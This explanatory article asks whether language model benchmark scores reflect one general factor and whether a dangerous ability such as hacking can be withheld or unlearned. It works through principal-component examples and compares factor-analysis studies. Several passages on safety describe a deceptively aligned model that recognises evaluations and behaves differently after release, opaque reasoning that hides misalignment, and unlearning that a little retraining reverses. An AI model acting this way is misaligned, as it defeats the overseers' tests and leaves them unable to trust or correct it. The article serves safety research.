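# The general factor in language model abilities, and whether one dangerous ability can be held back

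## The argument that a dangerous ability cannot be separated from general ability

The general factor in language model abilities is a hypothesized single ability that would account for most of the differences between language models on very different tests, from graduate chemistry to software repair. It matters for AI safety because some researchers and companies want to hold back one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, while a model's other abilities keep improving. That may be impossible if a single ability underlies nearly everything a model can do.

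### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) documents a fairly small model with 30 billion of them. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

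Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns broad knowledge from an enormous and varied mass of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In mid-training, the model learns from a much smaller body of text, chosen to teach particular skills. The model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, and the team tested candidate datasets to see which abilities each one improved. The recipe in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave 45% of mid-training tokens to coding, 30% to science, engineering and mathematics, and 15% to general knowledge. The last 10% repeated pretraining text so that the model would keep what it had already learned. The Beam developers describe their aim as teaching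 "specific, often niche behaviors and skills".

Post-training, the last stage, includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from a specific dataset, often worked examples from one domain. In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Until about 2025 most progress came from larger models and longer pretraining. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of it has come from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. This gives developers more opportunity to hold back an ability, because they target particular abilities during mid-training and post-training and can choose not to target that one.

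A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. MMLU consists of undergraduate exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU and above 80% on GPQA. These scores can be misleading because the questions may have appeared in a model's training data (contamination), and because good results in controlled tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice.

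### Why hold back one ability

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a new model can slow down the whole model, but this also holds back its abilities in fields such as medicine and mathematics. Two companies did this in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had hacking skill at the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety rules, and it paused work and slowed the model down (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the company's pace to tighter security in its research environments, wider monitoring and more alignment research. In November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to build protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left room for a longer delay (Johnson,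 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, by the research organisation Forethought, sketches a narrower restriction that would give up fewer of AI's benefits. An international project would have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build everything else, and governments would pay for helpful abilities such as forecasting. Forethought singles out automated AI research because it expects progress to become extremely fast once machines can do that work, leaving people little time to respond. It concedes that someone might get around the restriction by training the forbidden ability into a permitted model.

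The other reason for delay is that situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, can undermine tests of alignment. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match what its developers intend, and many checks on it assume that the model cannot see through the check. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes how a badly aligned model that can tell when its overseers are evaluating it, and knows how the evaluation works, could pass the first time it is tested and then behave differently after release. The overseers would get no warning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, since a model that acts on the difference could make the results useless as a guide to deployment.

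If a method will fail once models have some ability, delaying that ability gives more time to test and improve the method. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) comes close to stating this idea. Situational awareness is a precondition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. A kind of model with little incentive to acquire situational awareness would therefore have a longer "fully safe period". The paper adds in a footnote that such a model might be less competitive.

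Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, it aims to make AI able to do safety research by itself sooner, relative to more dangerous milestones. The models that take over this research should be as weak as possible at opaque reasoning, which leaves no record that people can read, because skill at it makes hidden misalignment more likely.

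### The argument in four premises

All these plans assume that a developer can move one ability by itself. The argument against them runs as follows.

1. Scores on different benchmarks move together across models.
2. They do so because models have one underlying ability.
3. The dangerous ability draws on that underlying ability too.
4. So a developer cannot lower the dangerous ability, or keep it from rising, while the rest advances.

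The fourth is meant to follow from the other three, but it is also a claim that experiments can check directly.

The LessWrong forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes a similar argument about helpful abilities. Its author doubts that anyone can speed up an ability such as philosophical reasoning without speeding up AI research in general. The author points out that training on logic problems has raised models' scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks, and that telling models to think step by step, which looked like a small prompting trick, helped on many kinds of tasks and helped lead to today's reasoning models. The author would count it as evidence against this view if developers had advanced a narrow ability in a language model by a method with no wider use.

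*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single number per model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks very well. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing a table of scores with fewer dimensions, also produced one dominant dimension, which accounted for about half of the variation. The finding would weaken if it held only for the kinds of test that developers train for. Epoch AI therefore suggests trying an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, though outsiders do not know what a model saw in training and so cannot be sure what counts as unusual. A model can be far better at exams than at projects that take several days, but both abilities can still improve from one model to the next, so uneven ability does not contradict the premise that abilities rise together.

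The cause of the pattern is harder to establish, because rival explanations would produce much the same table of scores. Developers may improve one thing that raises every ability, or they may work on each ability separately because customers want all of them, in which case the scores rise together mainly because the same developer funds all the work. Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world, and leans slightly towards the contingent one. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data fits the contingent world, but it would also make sense if specialised training carried over well to other tasks. Training a model on one kind of task and testing whether its scores rise on the kinds left out would give better evidence than any table of finished models.

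Even if a general factor exists, a dangerous ability might be separate from it. To show that it isn't, one would want scores on its benchmark to rise and fall with scores on other benchmarks across models, and the ability to improve in models that nobody trained for it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seems to be an example of the second. The company kept the model from general release because it was "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, that skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, without security as a target. *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, another forum post, makes a similar argument about situational awareness, because a model works better the more it knows about its surroundings, and users therefore have every reason to supply that knowledge. *Scheming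 AIs* (2023) is more hopeful, on the ground that situational awareness breaks down into components and precursor abilities that may be easier to study.

Whether a dangerous ability can be separated from general ability probably depends on the ability. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* contrasts facts about viruses, or about the people who run an AI company, with hacking skill. Such facts are very hard to work out from scratch, so a model without them would probably stay without them, however well it reasoned. But a model that helps students with practice hacking contests has the knowledge a criminal needs, so deleting facts cannot stop the criminal without also hindering the students. According to the post, models will also rediscover more of the missing information as they grow stronger. If so, dangerous abilities will become harder to separate with each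 generation.

### Removal, withholding and how to measure them

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. A shared cause need not be the only cause. Suppose that a model's score on the dangerous ability, T, is a sum of two parts:

T = aG + bS

Here G is general ability, S is the amount of training aimed at the dangerous ability, and a and b are their respective weights. The first three premises require a to be well above zero. The conclusion also requires b to be close to zero, which is a separate empirical claim.

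The target ability is the dangerous ability that a developer wants to hold back, and the retained abilities are everything the developer wants the model to keep. Removal means making a model worse at the target ability than it would otherwise be. A developer can try to do this by deleting a subject from the pretraining text, or by training a finished model until it performs badly on that subject. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "removal" only when nobody can bring the ability back, and call the weaker result suppression. They say many existing methods only suppress abilities.

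Withholding means leaving out training aimed at the target ability and doing the rest. For example, a developer whose mid-training data includes exercises in breaking into software can drop those exercises and keep the other coding data.

Removing a dangerous ability can weaken abilities the model is meant to keep. For example, a model might fall from 60 to 30 on a hacking benchmark but also from 70 to 66 on general programming. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) suggests that this happens because unlearning, which is further training meant to erase an ability, tends to disrupt internal patterns that harmful and harmless abilities share. The disruption also makes unlearning easy to reverse, because retraining the model on a little harmful data repairs the shared patterns and restores the harmful ability. In the CIR experiments, unlearning became vulnerable to this once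 general performance had dropped by as little as 0.1%. Removing an ability can also make a model refuse requests needlessly. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that limits on abilities, more than alignment training itself, cause most of the performance that models lose in post-training.

With withholding, the usual worry is that the target ability arrives anyway. The spillover share puts a number on this: it is the part of the gain in the target ability that comes even when the developer leaves out the training aimed at it. Take an invented case. An old model scores 20 on a benchmark of the target ability. Its successor, with full training, scores 80. The same successor without the targeted training scores 65. The full gain is 60 points, of which 45 came regardless, so the share is

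(65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75%.

In the equation, growth in G accounts for 45 points of the gain and S for 15. If G accounted for the whole gain, withholding would achieve nothing, and if it accounted for none, withholding would stop the target ability from improving while the model's other abilities improved.

A spillover share also gives a rough estimate of how long withholding delays an ability. If each generation of models brings the same gains as the last, and the share is s, a developer who keeps withholding will need (1 − s)/s further generations to reach the score that full training would have given. A share of 75% means a delay of a third of a generation, 50% means one generation, and 25% means three. Scores rarely rise by the same amount each generation, so these figures are useful only for telling a short delay from a long one.

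Decoupling means removing or withholding an ability so that it falls or lags while the model's other abilities lose little. A low spillover share is not enough to show this, because the omitted training may also have taught something useful. Practice at finding security holes, for example, probably makes a model a better programmer. The share can also mislead near the top of a benchmark. If the fully trained successor would have scored far above 100 on a longer test, the ceiling shrinks its measured gain and makes the spillover look larger than it was. Calculating the share requires two versions of the successor, one with the targeted training and one without, so a developer who trains only the restricted version has to estimate the other's score.

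## How principal components reduce many benchmark scores to a few numbers

The claim that benchmark scores move together is based on a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis replaces the columns with fewer new ones, called principal components, each a weighted sum of the original scores. The method picks the weights so that the first component captures as much of the differences between models as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compiled such a table for 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, and five of its rows are enough to show how the method works.

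### Five models and three benchmarks

The rows below give percentage scores on MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and HumanEval (programming problems). The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. CodeLlama is a version of Llama-2 with extra training on code. The last two columns show the results of the calculation.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | First component | Second component |
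|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 27.0 | 76.3 | 1.2 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 43.8 | 77.7 | 12.8 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 55.0 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Yi 34B | 76.4 | 85.7 | 26.8 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.2 | 86.0 | 45.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

The calculation begins by standardising each column, which means subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. HumanEval has an average of 26.7 and a standard deviation of 18.0, so CodeLlama's 47.6 becomes +1.16. HellaSwag's standard deviation is only 4.6, so without this step its scores would hardly affect the result.

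The next step is to compute the correlation between each pair of benchmarks by multiplying each model's two standardised scores and averaging the products across models. A correlation of 1 means that every model has the same standardised score on both benchmarks, and 0 means that the two sets of scores have no linear relation. MMLU correlates at 0.87 with HellaSwag and at 0.74 with HumanEval, but HellaSwag and HumanEval correlate at only 0.36.

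The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, among those whose squared weights add up to 1. A computer can find it by starting with equal weights, replacing each benchmark's weight with the weighted sum of that benchmark's correlations, rescaling, and repeating until the weights stop changing. In this table they settle at 0.65 for MMLU, 0.56 for HellaSwag and 0.51 for HumanEval. MMLU gets the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two. Yi's position on the component is 0.65 × 1.07 + 0.56 × 1.18 + 0.51 × 0.01, or about 1.4.

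Yi's position on the first component predicts its score on every benchmark. For HumanEval, the prediction is 0.69 standard deviations above the average, or about 39%, but Yi scored 26.8%. CodeLlama's position is zero, which predicts an average HumanEval score of about 27%, but it scored 47.6%. The method subtracts all these predictions from the table and repeats the search on what remains. The second component has a weight of 0.77 on HumanEval, −0.63 on HellaSwag and almost nothing on MMLU. It therefore separates models that are better at code than at common sense from models with the opposite profile, with CodeLlama at one end and Yi at the other.

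Each standardised column has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the three columns have a total variance of 3. The first component has a variance of 2.34, which is 78% of the total. The second accounts for 21% and the third for less than 1%.

The share of variance a component explains measures how much it reduces the errors in guessing scores. Suppose someone guesses every score in a table using the average for that benchmark, and adds up the squared errors. They then guess again, this time knowing each model's position on the component. If the new total is a fifth of the old one, the component "explains 80% of the variance." The typical error shrinks by less than 80%, because the total uses squared errors. The square root of 0.2 is about 0.45, so the typical error is still about 45% as large as before. The calculation uses only the scores, so it doesn't show what causes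 them.

All three weights in the first component are positive, so a model that improves on any of the benchmarks scores higher on that component. A first component with this property is called the general component. It is a statistical summary, and the general factor is one proposed explanation of it.

### What one component leaves over

An idealised table shows how much room a large general component leaves for individual strengths and weaknesses. Let there be T benchmarks, every pair of which correlates at r. No benchmark differs from any other, so the first component gives them all the same weight, 1/√T. Its variance is the sum of every entry in the correlation table divided by T. The table has T ones on its diagonal and T(T − 1) entries equal to r, so the variance is 1 + (T − 1)r. The total variance is T, and the share that the first component explains is

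(1 + (T − 1)r) / T.

With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between every pair, the general component accounts for (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17, or 75%, of the variance. The other 16 components account for about 1.6% each. A chart of these shares would have one tall bar and 16 tiny ones, and a reader might naturally conclude that only the general component matters.

Each benchmark still has a residual, the part of its scores that the general component does not predict. The residual has a variance of 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5, half the benchmark's. If a benchmark's standard deviation is 18 points, like HumanEval's in the table above, the prediction is typically off by 9 points. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind does not shrink the residual. With 100 of them, the first component would explain 73% of the variance, and the residual would still be about half a standard deviation.

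In this idealised table, a model 1.5 standard deviations above average on the general component has an expected score about 1.3 standard deviations above average on each benchmark. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about one such model in 200 will be no better than average on a given benchmark. About one in twelve will be no better than average on at least one of the 17, even if nobody tried to make it weak there.

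A developer who tried could build a model that departs far from the usual pattern, in which scores rise and fall together, and the variance shares would barely change. Suppose a model scores 1.3 standard deviations above the average on 16 benchmarks and 1.5 below it on the seventeenth, a test of hacking. If this model joins a group of about a hundred ordinary ones, the share that the first component explains falls by less than half a percentage point. A share of 75% or 80% describes how the models in the table usually differ, and doesn't limit how far one model can depart from the pattern.

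Residuals can affect practical choices too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models into reward models, which score other models' answers during reinforcement learning. They checked which of 33 ordinary benchmarks would have predicted the best starting points. Several correlated with the final results at 0.8 or more, but a correlation of 0.8 still leaves a residual of 0.6 standard deviations, and the top models on a benchmark often didn't make the best reward models. A formula combining four benchmarks with the number of parameters identified the top five to ten models better than any single benchmark, with about 18% more overlap on average.

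### Ruan and colleagues' 77 models

The full table in Ruan and colleagues' paper covers 21 model families, each built by one recipe at one or more sizes. They used only base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. Most were general-purpose, such as Llama-2, Qwen and Falcon. The table also includes the Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text, and several families that specialise in code, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. The models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters.

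Besides MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, the eight benchmarks included ARC-C and Winogrande for commonsense reasoning, GSM8K for mathematics, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and XWinograd for commonsense questions in several languages. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. For a separate set of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the first three explained 98.6%. Other studies find different numbers of dimensions, partly because they use different models and benchmarks.

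Ruan and colleagues interpret the three components as general, reasoning and programming ability. Readers can check these labels against the weights in their paper.

| Benchmark | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ARC-C | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
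| Winogrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |

The first component can fairly be called "general" because all its weights are positive, but the weights are far from equal. Ruan and colleagues subtracted each benchmark's average but did not divide by the standard deviation, because the scores already lay between 0 and 1. Benchmarks with a wide spread therefore count for more, and GSM8K and MMLU together account for half of the total squared weight. TruthfulQA has very little weight. In one family, Pythia, TruthfulQA scores even fell with size, from 47.5% for the smallest model to 33.0% for the largest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some individual tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few.

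The name "reasoning" fits the second component less well, because the component rises with scores in mathematics and programming but falls with scores in common sense. A model can therefore move up on it by getting worse at HellaSwag. In the OPT family, HellaSwag scores rose from 31% for the smallest model to 76% for the largest, while HumanEval scores stayed close to zero. The larger models therefore rank lower on "reasoning" than the smaller ones, although they are better at nearly everything the benchmarks measure. The third component is mostly HumanEval, with negative weights on mathematics and general knowledge, and is best understood as coding skill beyond what a model's other scores would suggest.

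### Three equations from compute to abilities

Ruan and colleagues wanted to forecast how models would do on difficult tasks, and summarised their hypothesis in three equations. Take a model m from family f. Let C be its training compute, S a short list of numbers that describes its abilities, B its error rate on an ordinary benchmark and E its error rate on some harder task. Then

S ≈ θ_f · log(C) + ν_f

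B ≈ γ · S

logit(E) ≈ β · S + α

In the first equation, each ability in S changes by a fixed amount, θ_f, every time compute grows tenfold. Both θ_f and the starting point, ν_f, depend on the model family. The second equation makes each benchmark result a weighted sum of the abilities, with weights γ that are the same for every family. Because the weights are shared, the researchers can use principal component analysis to estimate S from a model's benchmark scores. They used three components, so S is a list of three numbers. In the third equation, logit(E) is log(E / (1 − E)), which maps a rate between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so performance on the harder task follows an S-shaped curve as abilities grow.

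Only θ and ν depend on the family f. Families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into abilities, but the equations predict the same performance on every task for any two models with the same S, whoever built them. This assumption matters for holding back one ability. In the previous section's equation T = aG + bS, training aimed at the dangerous ability had its own term. The three equations have no such term, so if a developer left out training on one subject, the predictions would change only as far as the omission changed scores on the eight ordinary benchmarks.

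Ruan and colleagues tested the first equation family by family. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^22 operations for Llama-2 7B. The first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.9 in each of the 12 families they plotted. The slopes differed a great deal, with a tenfold increase in compute raising the first component by 0.52 in Llama-2 and by 0.13 in OPT. Some of these families have only three or four models, and almost any steady improvement looks straight over so few points. Still, the pattern held for Pythia and OPT, which have eight models each.

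The other two components followed compute less regularly. For the second component, R² was 0.08 in Qwen1.5 and 0.00 in Falcon, and for the third it was 0.04 and 0.01. As compute grew, the second component moved in one direction in Llama-2 and in the opposite direction in Pythia and OPT. More compute reliably made models better overall, but whether the gains favoured code, mathematics or common sense depended on the family. Kearns (2026) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, though there are other possible explanations for it.

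Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, object that this approach needs a separate coefficient for each pairing of model family and benchmark, and therefore fits poorly and predicts weakly. In their alternative, families start with different abilities, but size and training data raise those abilities at the same rate in every family. They fitted it to 12 benchmarks and hundreds of models and found that skills grew in different patterns, which no single law could describe. Their objection applies mainly to forecasts that start from compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues' best-known forecasts start from a model's measured benchmark scores.

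### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues also made these forecasts for agents, which are models that take many steps to complete a task, such as operating a computer or playing a game. They took scores from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and set aside the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard). They fitted the third equation to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the ones they had set aside, which were well above the rest. With three components, the typical error was about 0.015 on AgentBench and 0.06 on AgentBoard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

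This is good evidence for one part of the inseparability argument. A model's results on exams, common sense, mathematics and short programs were enough to predict its performance on agent tasks, even though those tasks look quite unlike exam questions. Programming skill contributed most to the predictions on both collections. The result suggests that a model is unlikely to stay poor at acting as an agent while it improves at everything else.

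The forecasts got worse when Ruan and colleagues used only the general component, even though it explains nearly 80% of the variance. The typical error rose to about 0.075 on AgentBench and 0.14 on AgentBoard. The difference was greater for three-digit subtraction, one of several tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because models seemed to acquire them suddenly. When Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to small models and used it to predict larger ones, the general component alone gave a typical error of 0.6, compared with 0.27 from compute alone and 0.13 from three components.

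The fitted formula for subtraction gives its largest weight to XWinograd, the multilingual commonsense benchmark, and a negative weight to Winogrande, which tests common sense in English. Models are unlikely to use knowledge of foreign languages to subtract. The formula works because models that did well on XWinograd, relative to their other scores, also tended to be good at subtraction. Such a formula can forecast well without showing which abilities depend on which, so a developer who made a model worse at XWinograd should not expect its subtraction to suffer.

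To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and then checked them against 20 models that appeared by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate and beat those based on compute, although they were somewhat off for mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning. The method also forecast scores on newer, harder benchmarks such as GPQA reasonably well. Kearns's alternative, which separates a model's size from its abilities, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately, so three principal components are probably not the best summary available.

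### The models missing from the table

Developers built every model family in the table to be broadly good, good at code or good in many languages, and none built one to lack a particular ability. The first component shows that scores rise together when developers make models in these usual ways. The argument against selective delay is about what would happen if a developer tried to hold one ability back, and the table contains no direct evidence about that.

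The data contain some large accidental gaps between abilities. StarCoder's biggest model and OPT 66B used similar amounts of training compute, 9.3 × 10^22 and 7.1 × 10^22 operations. StarCoder scored 34% on HumanEval and 47% on HellaSwag, while OPT scored 1% and 76%. The choice of training text moved the two scores about 30 points in opposite directions. XGLM, a multilingual family, scored zero on HumanEval at all four sizes, even as its XWinograd score rose from 59% to 70%, probably because its training text contained very little code.

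Phi-2 comes closest to the model that a cautious developer would want. It took about a quarter of the compute of Llama-2 7B but scored higher on MMLU (58% against 44%) and far higher on HumanEval (49% against 13%). On XWinograd, it scored only 53%, against 75% for Llama-2. The smallest OPT model scored 50%, which is what guessing between two answers would give. Phi-2 probably saw little text in other languages. A model can evidently be strong for its size and still have almost no ability in one area. But languages may be easier to leave out than hacking, which shares more with ordinary programming, and Phi-2 was small by the standards of 2024 and tiny by those of today.

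Ruan and colleagues list other limits. They did not account for contamination, and they measured abilities mostly with simple prompts. They left other setups, such as fine-tuning or using more computation when the model is used, to later work. Much of the progress since then has come from methods of this kind.

Later data suggest that the balance between abilities can shift. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks, and estimated the best scores developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Estimates from earlier generations stayed accurate for later ones on four of the six. In mathematics, however, the attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising because developers found ways to improve it without more pretraining,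 most likely in post-training. This doesn't show whether developers could also hold a dangerous ability below the level that compute alone would predict.

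## How many dimensions studies find, and why they disagree

Ruan and colleagues used three components to summarise 77 models, but other researchers have counted from one to eight dimensions. More dimensions would seem to give a developer more room to build a model that is strong in most areas and weak in one. Most of the disagreement, though, comes from studies using different models, tests and statistical methods.

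### Counts from one to eight

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Later psychologists found the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores.

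In 2023 David Ilić analysed language models in this way and found one general factor, according to the ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which analysed 29 models, including several sizes of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models, scoring 0.70 on a standard index where 0.90 is the usual minimum.

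Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a larger study in 2024, which Kearns summarises. They narrowed 3,862 language models down to 591. They expected to find the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model built on those categories fitted the scores. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor that influenced every benchmark and explained about 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

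More recent studies vary just as much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in scores for 156 models. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks, from sentiment classification to legal questions, and found eight factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. The two largest studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website with scores for thousands of freely downloadable models. Kearns examined 19 kinds of puzzle from one of its benchmarks, such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used the models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks.

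Epoch AI found one dominant component and a much smaller second one in an analysis limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors (33%, 31%, 17%) |
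| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor (66%) and a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components | One component (about 50%), a second borderline |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of shared variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Factor analysis | General factor and one for each benchmark |
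| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | One component (90%) |

### Which models are in the table

A table that covers models from many years or of many sizes has a larger general component. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI points out that almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which other benchmarks may rank differently.

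The effect can be strong. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a quirk specific to that test. Across the models, general ability has a variance of 9 and each quirk has a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and with five tests the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 92% of the variance. If we keep only models of similar age and this halves the standard deviation of general ability, its variance falls to 2.25. Each quirk's variance is still 1, so the correlation drops to 2.25/3.25 = 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%.

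Two studies tried to correct for this. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark, and removing its effect reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Kearns did the same with the number of parameters, and the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Both corrections probably also remove some real general ability, because developers make models larger as part of making them better.

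Another problem is that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, made by fine-tuning or compressing one model or by merging the weights of several. Each copy resembles its parent, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 independent models would, and the most-copied families have the most influence on the result. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, which reduced their sample from 3,862 to 591. Hardy and colleagues kept the copies and estimated that about 9% of the variation came from differences between contributors, compared with 4% from differences in the models' architecture.

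An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, does not appear as a dimension, because it doesn't distinguish one model from another. If no model in a group could break into a computer system, a hacking benchmark would add nothing to any component, even if hacking later proved to be a separate ability. The ADeLe Team considers this a serious obstacle to using factor analysis on AI. The structure of human abilities is stable over time, but the population of models changes every few months.

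Adding people to the table makes the effect easy to see. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single number can rank people and models together. This led to a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for each model, with four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of that table is filled in, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different axes until the builders added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. The number four therefore depends partly on those assumptions.

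### Which tests are in the table

Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which depend only on the order in which each benchmark places the models. The median was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI's description of the analysis gives 15). It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

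These benchmarks resemble one another in some ways, since developers and researchers favour tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Less common tests may not fit the pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, though their average across all three tests correlated with that average at 0.86. The study tested only ten models, so the 0.09 correlation could easily be far off, but it suggests that a table of familiar tests overstates how general the general component is.

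Saturation, when the best models reach the top of a benchmark, has the opposite effect. Krakauer estimates that scores level off at about 94% on MMLU and about 92% on GPQA. Once the best models all score between 90% and 94%, their order depends on luck and on questions with a wrong answer key. The benchmark's correlations with other tests then fall, even if the models are no more specialised than before.

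Almost every table has missing scores, because developers stop running old benchmarks and nobody runs new ones on old models. Krakauer's table is only 42% full, so he dropped every model with a gap. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If those models are similar, the filled-in score follows the existing pattern more closely than a real one would, which exaggerates the main components. If two models have few tests in common, the choice of neighbours is close to arbitrary, and the filled-in scores add noise instead. Epoch AI's figure of one half could therefore be too high or too low.

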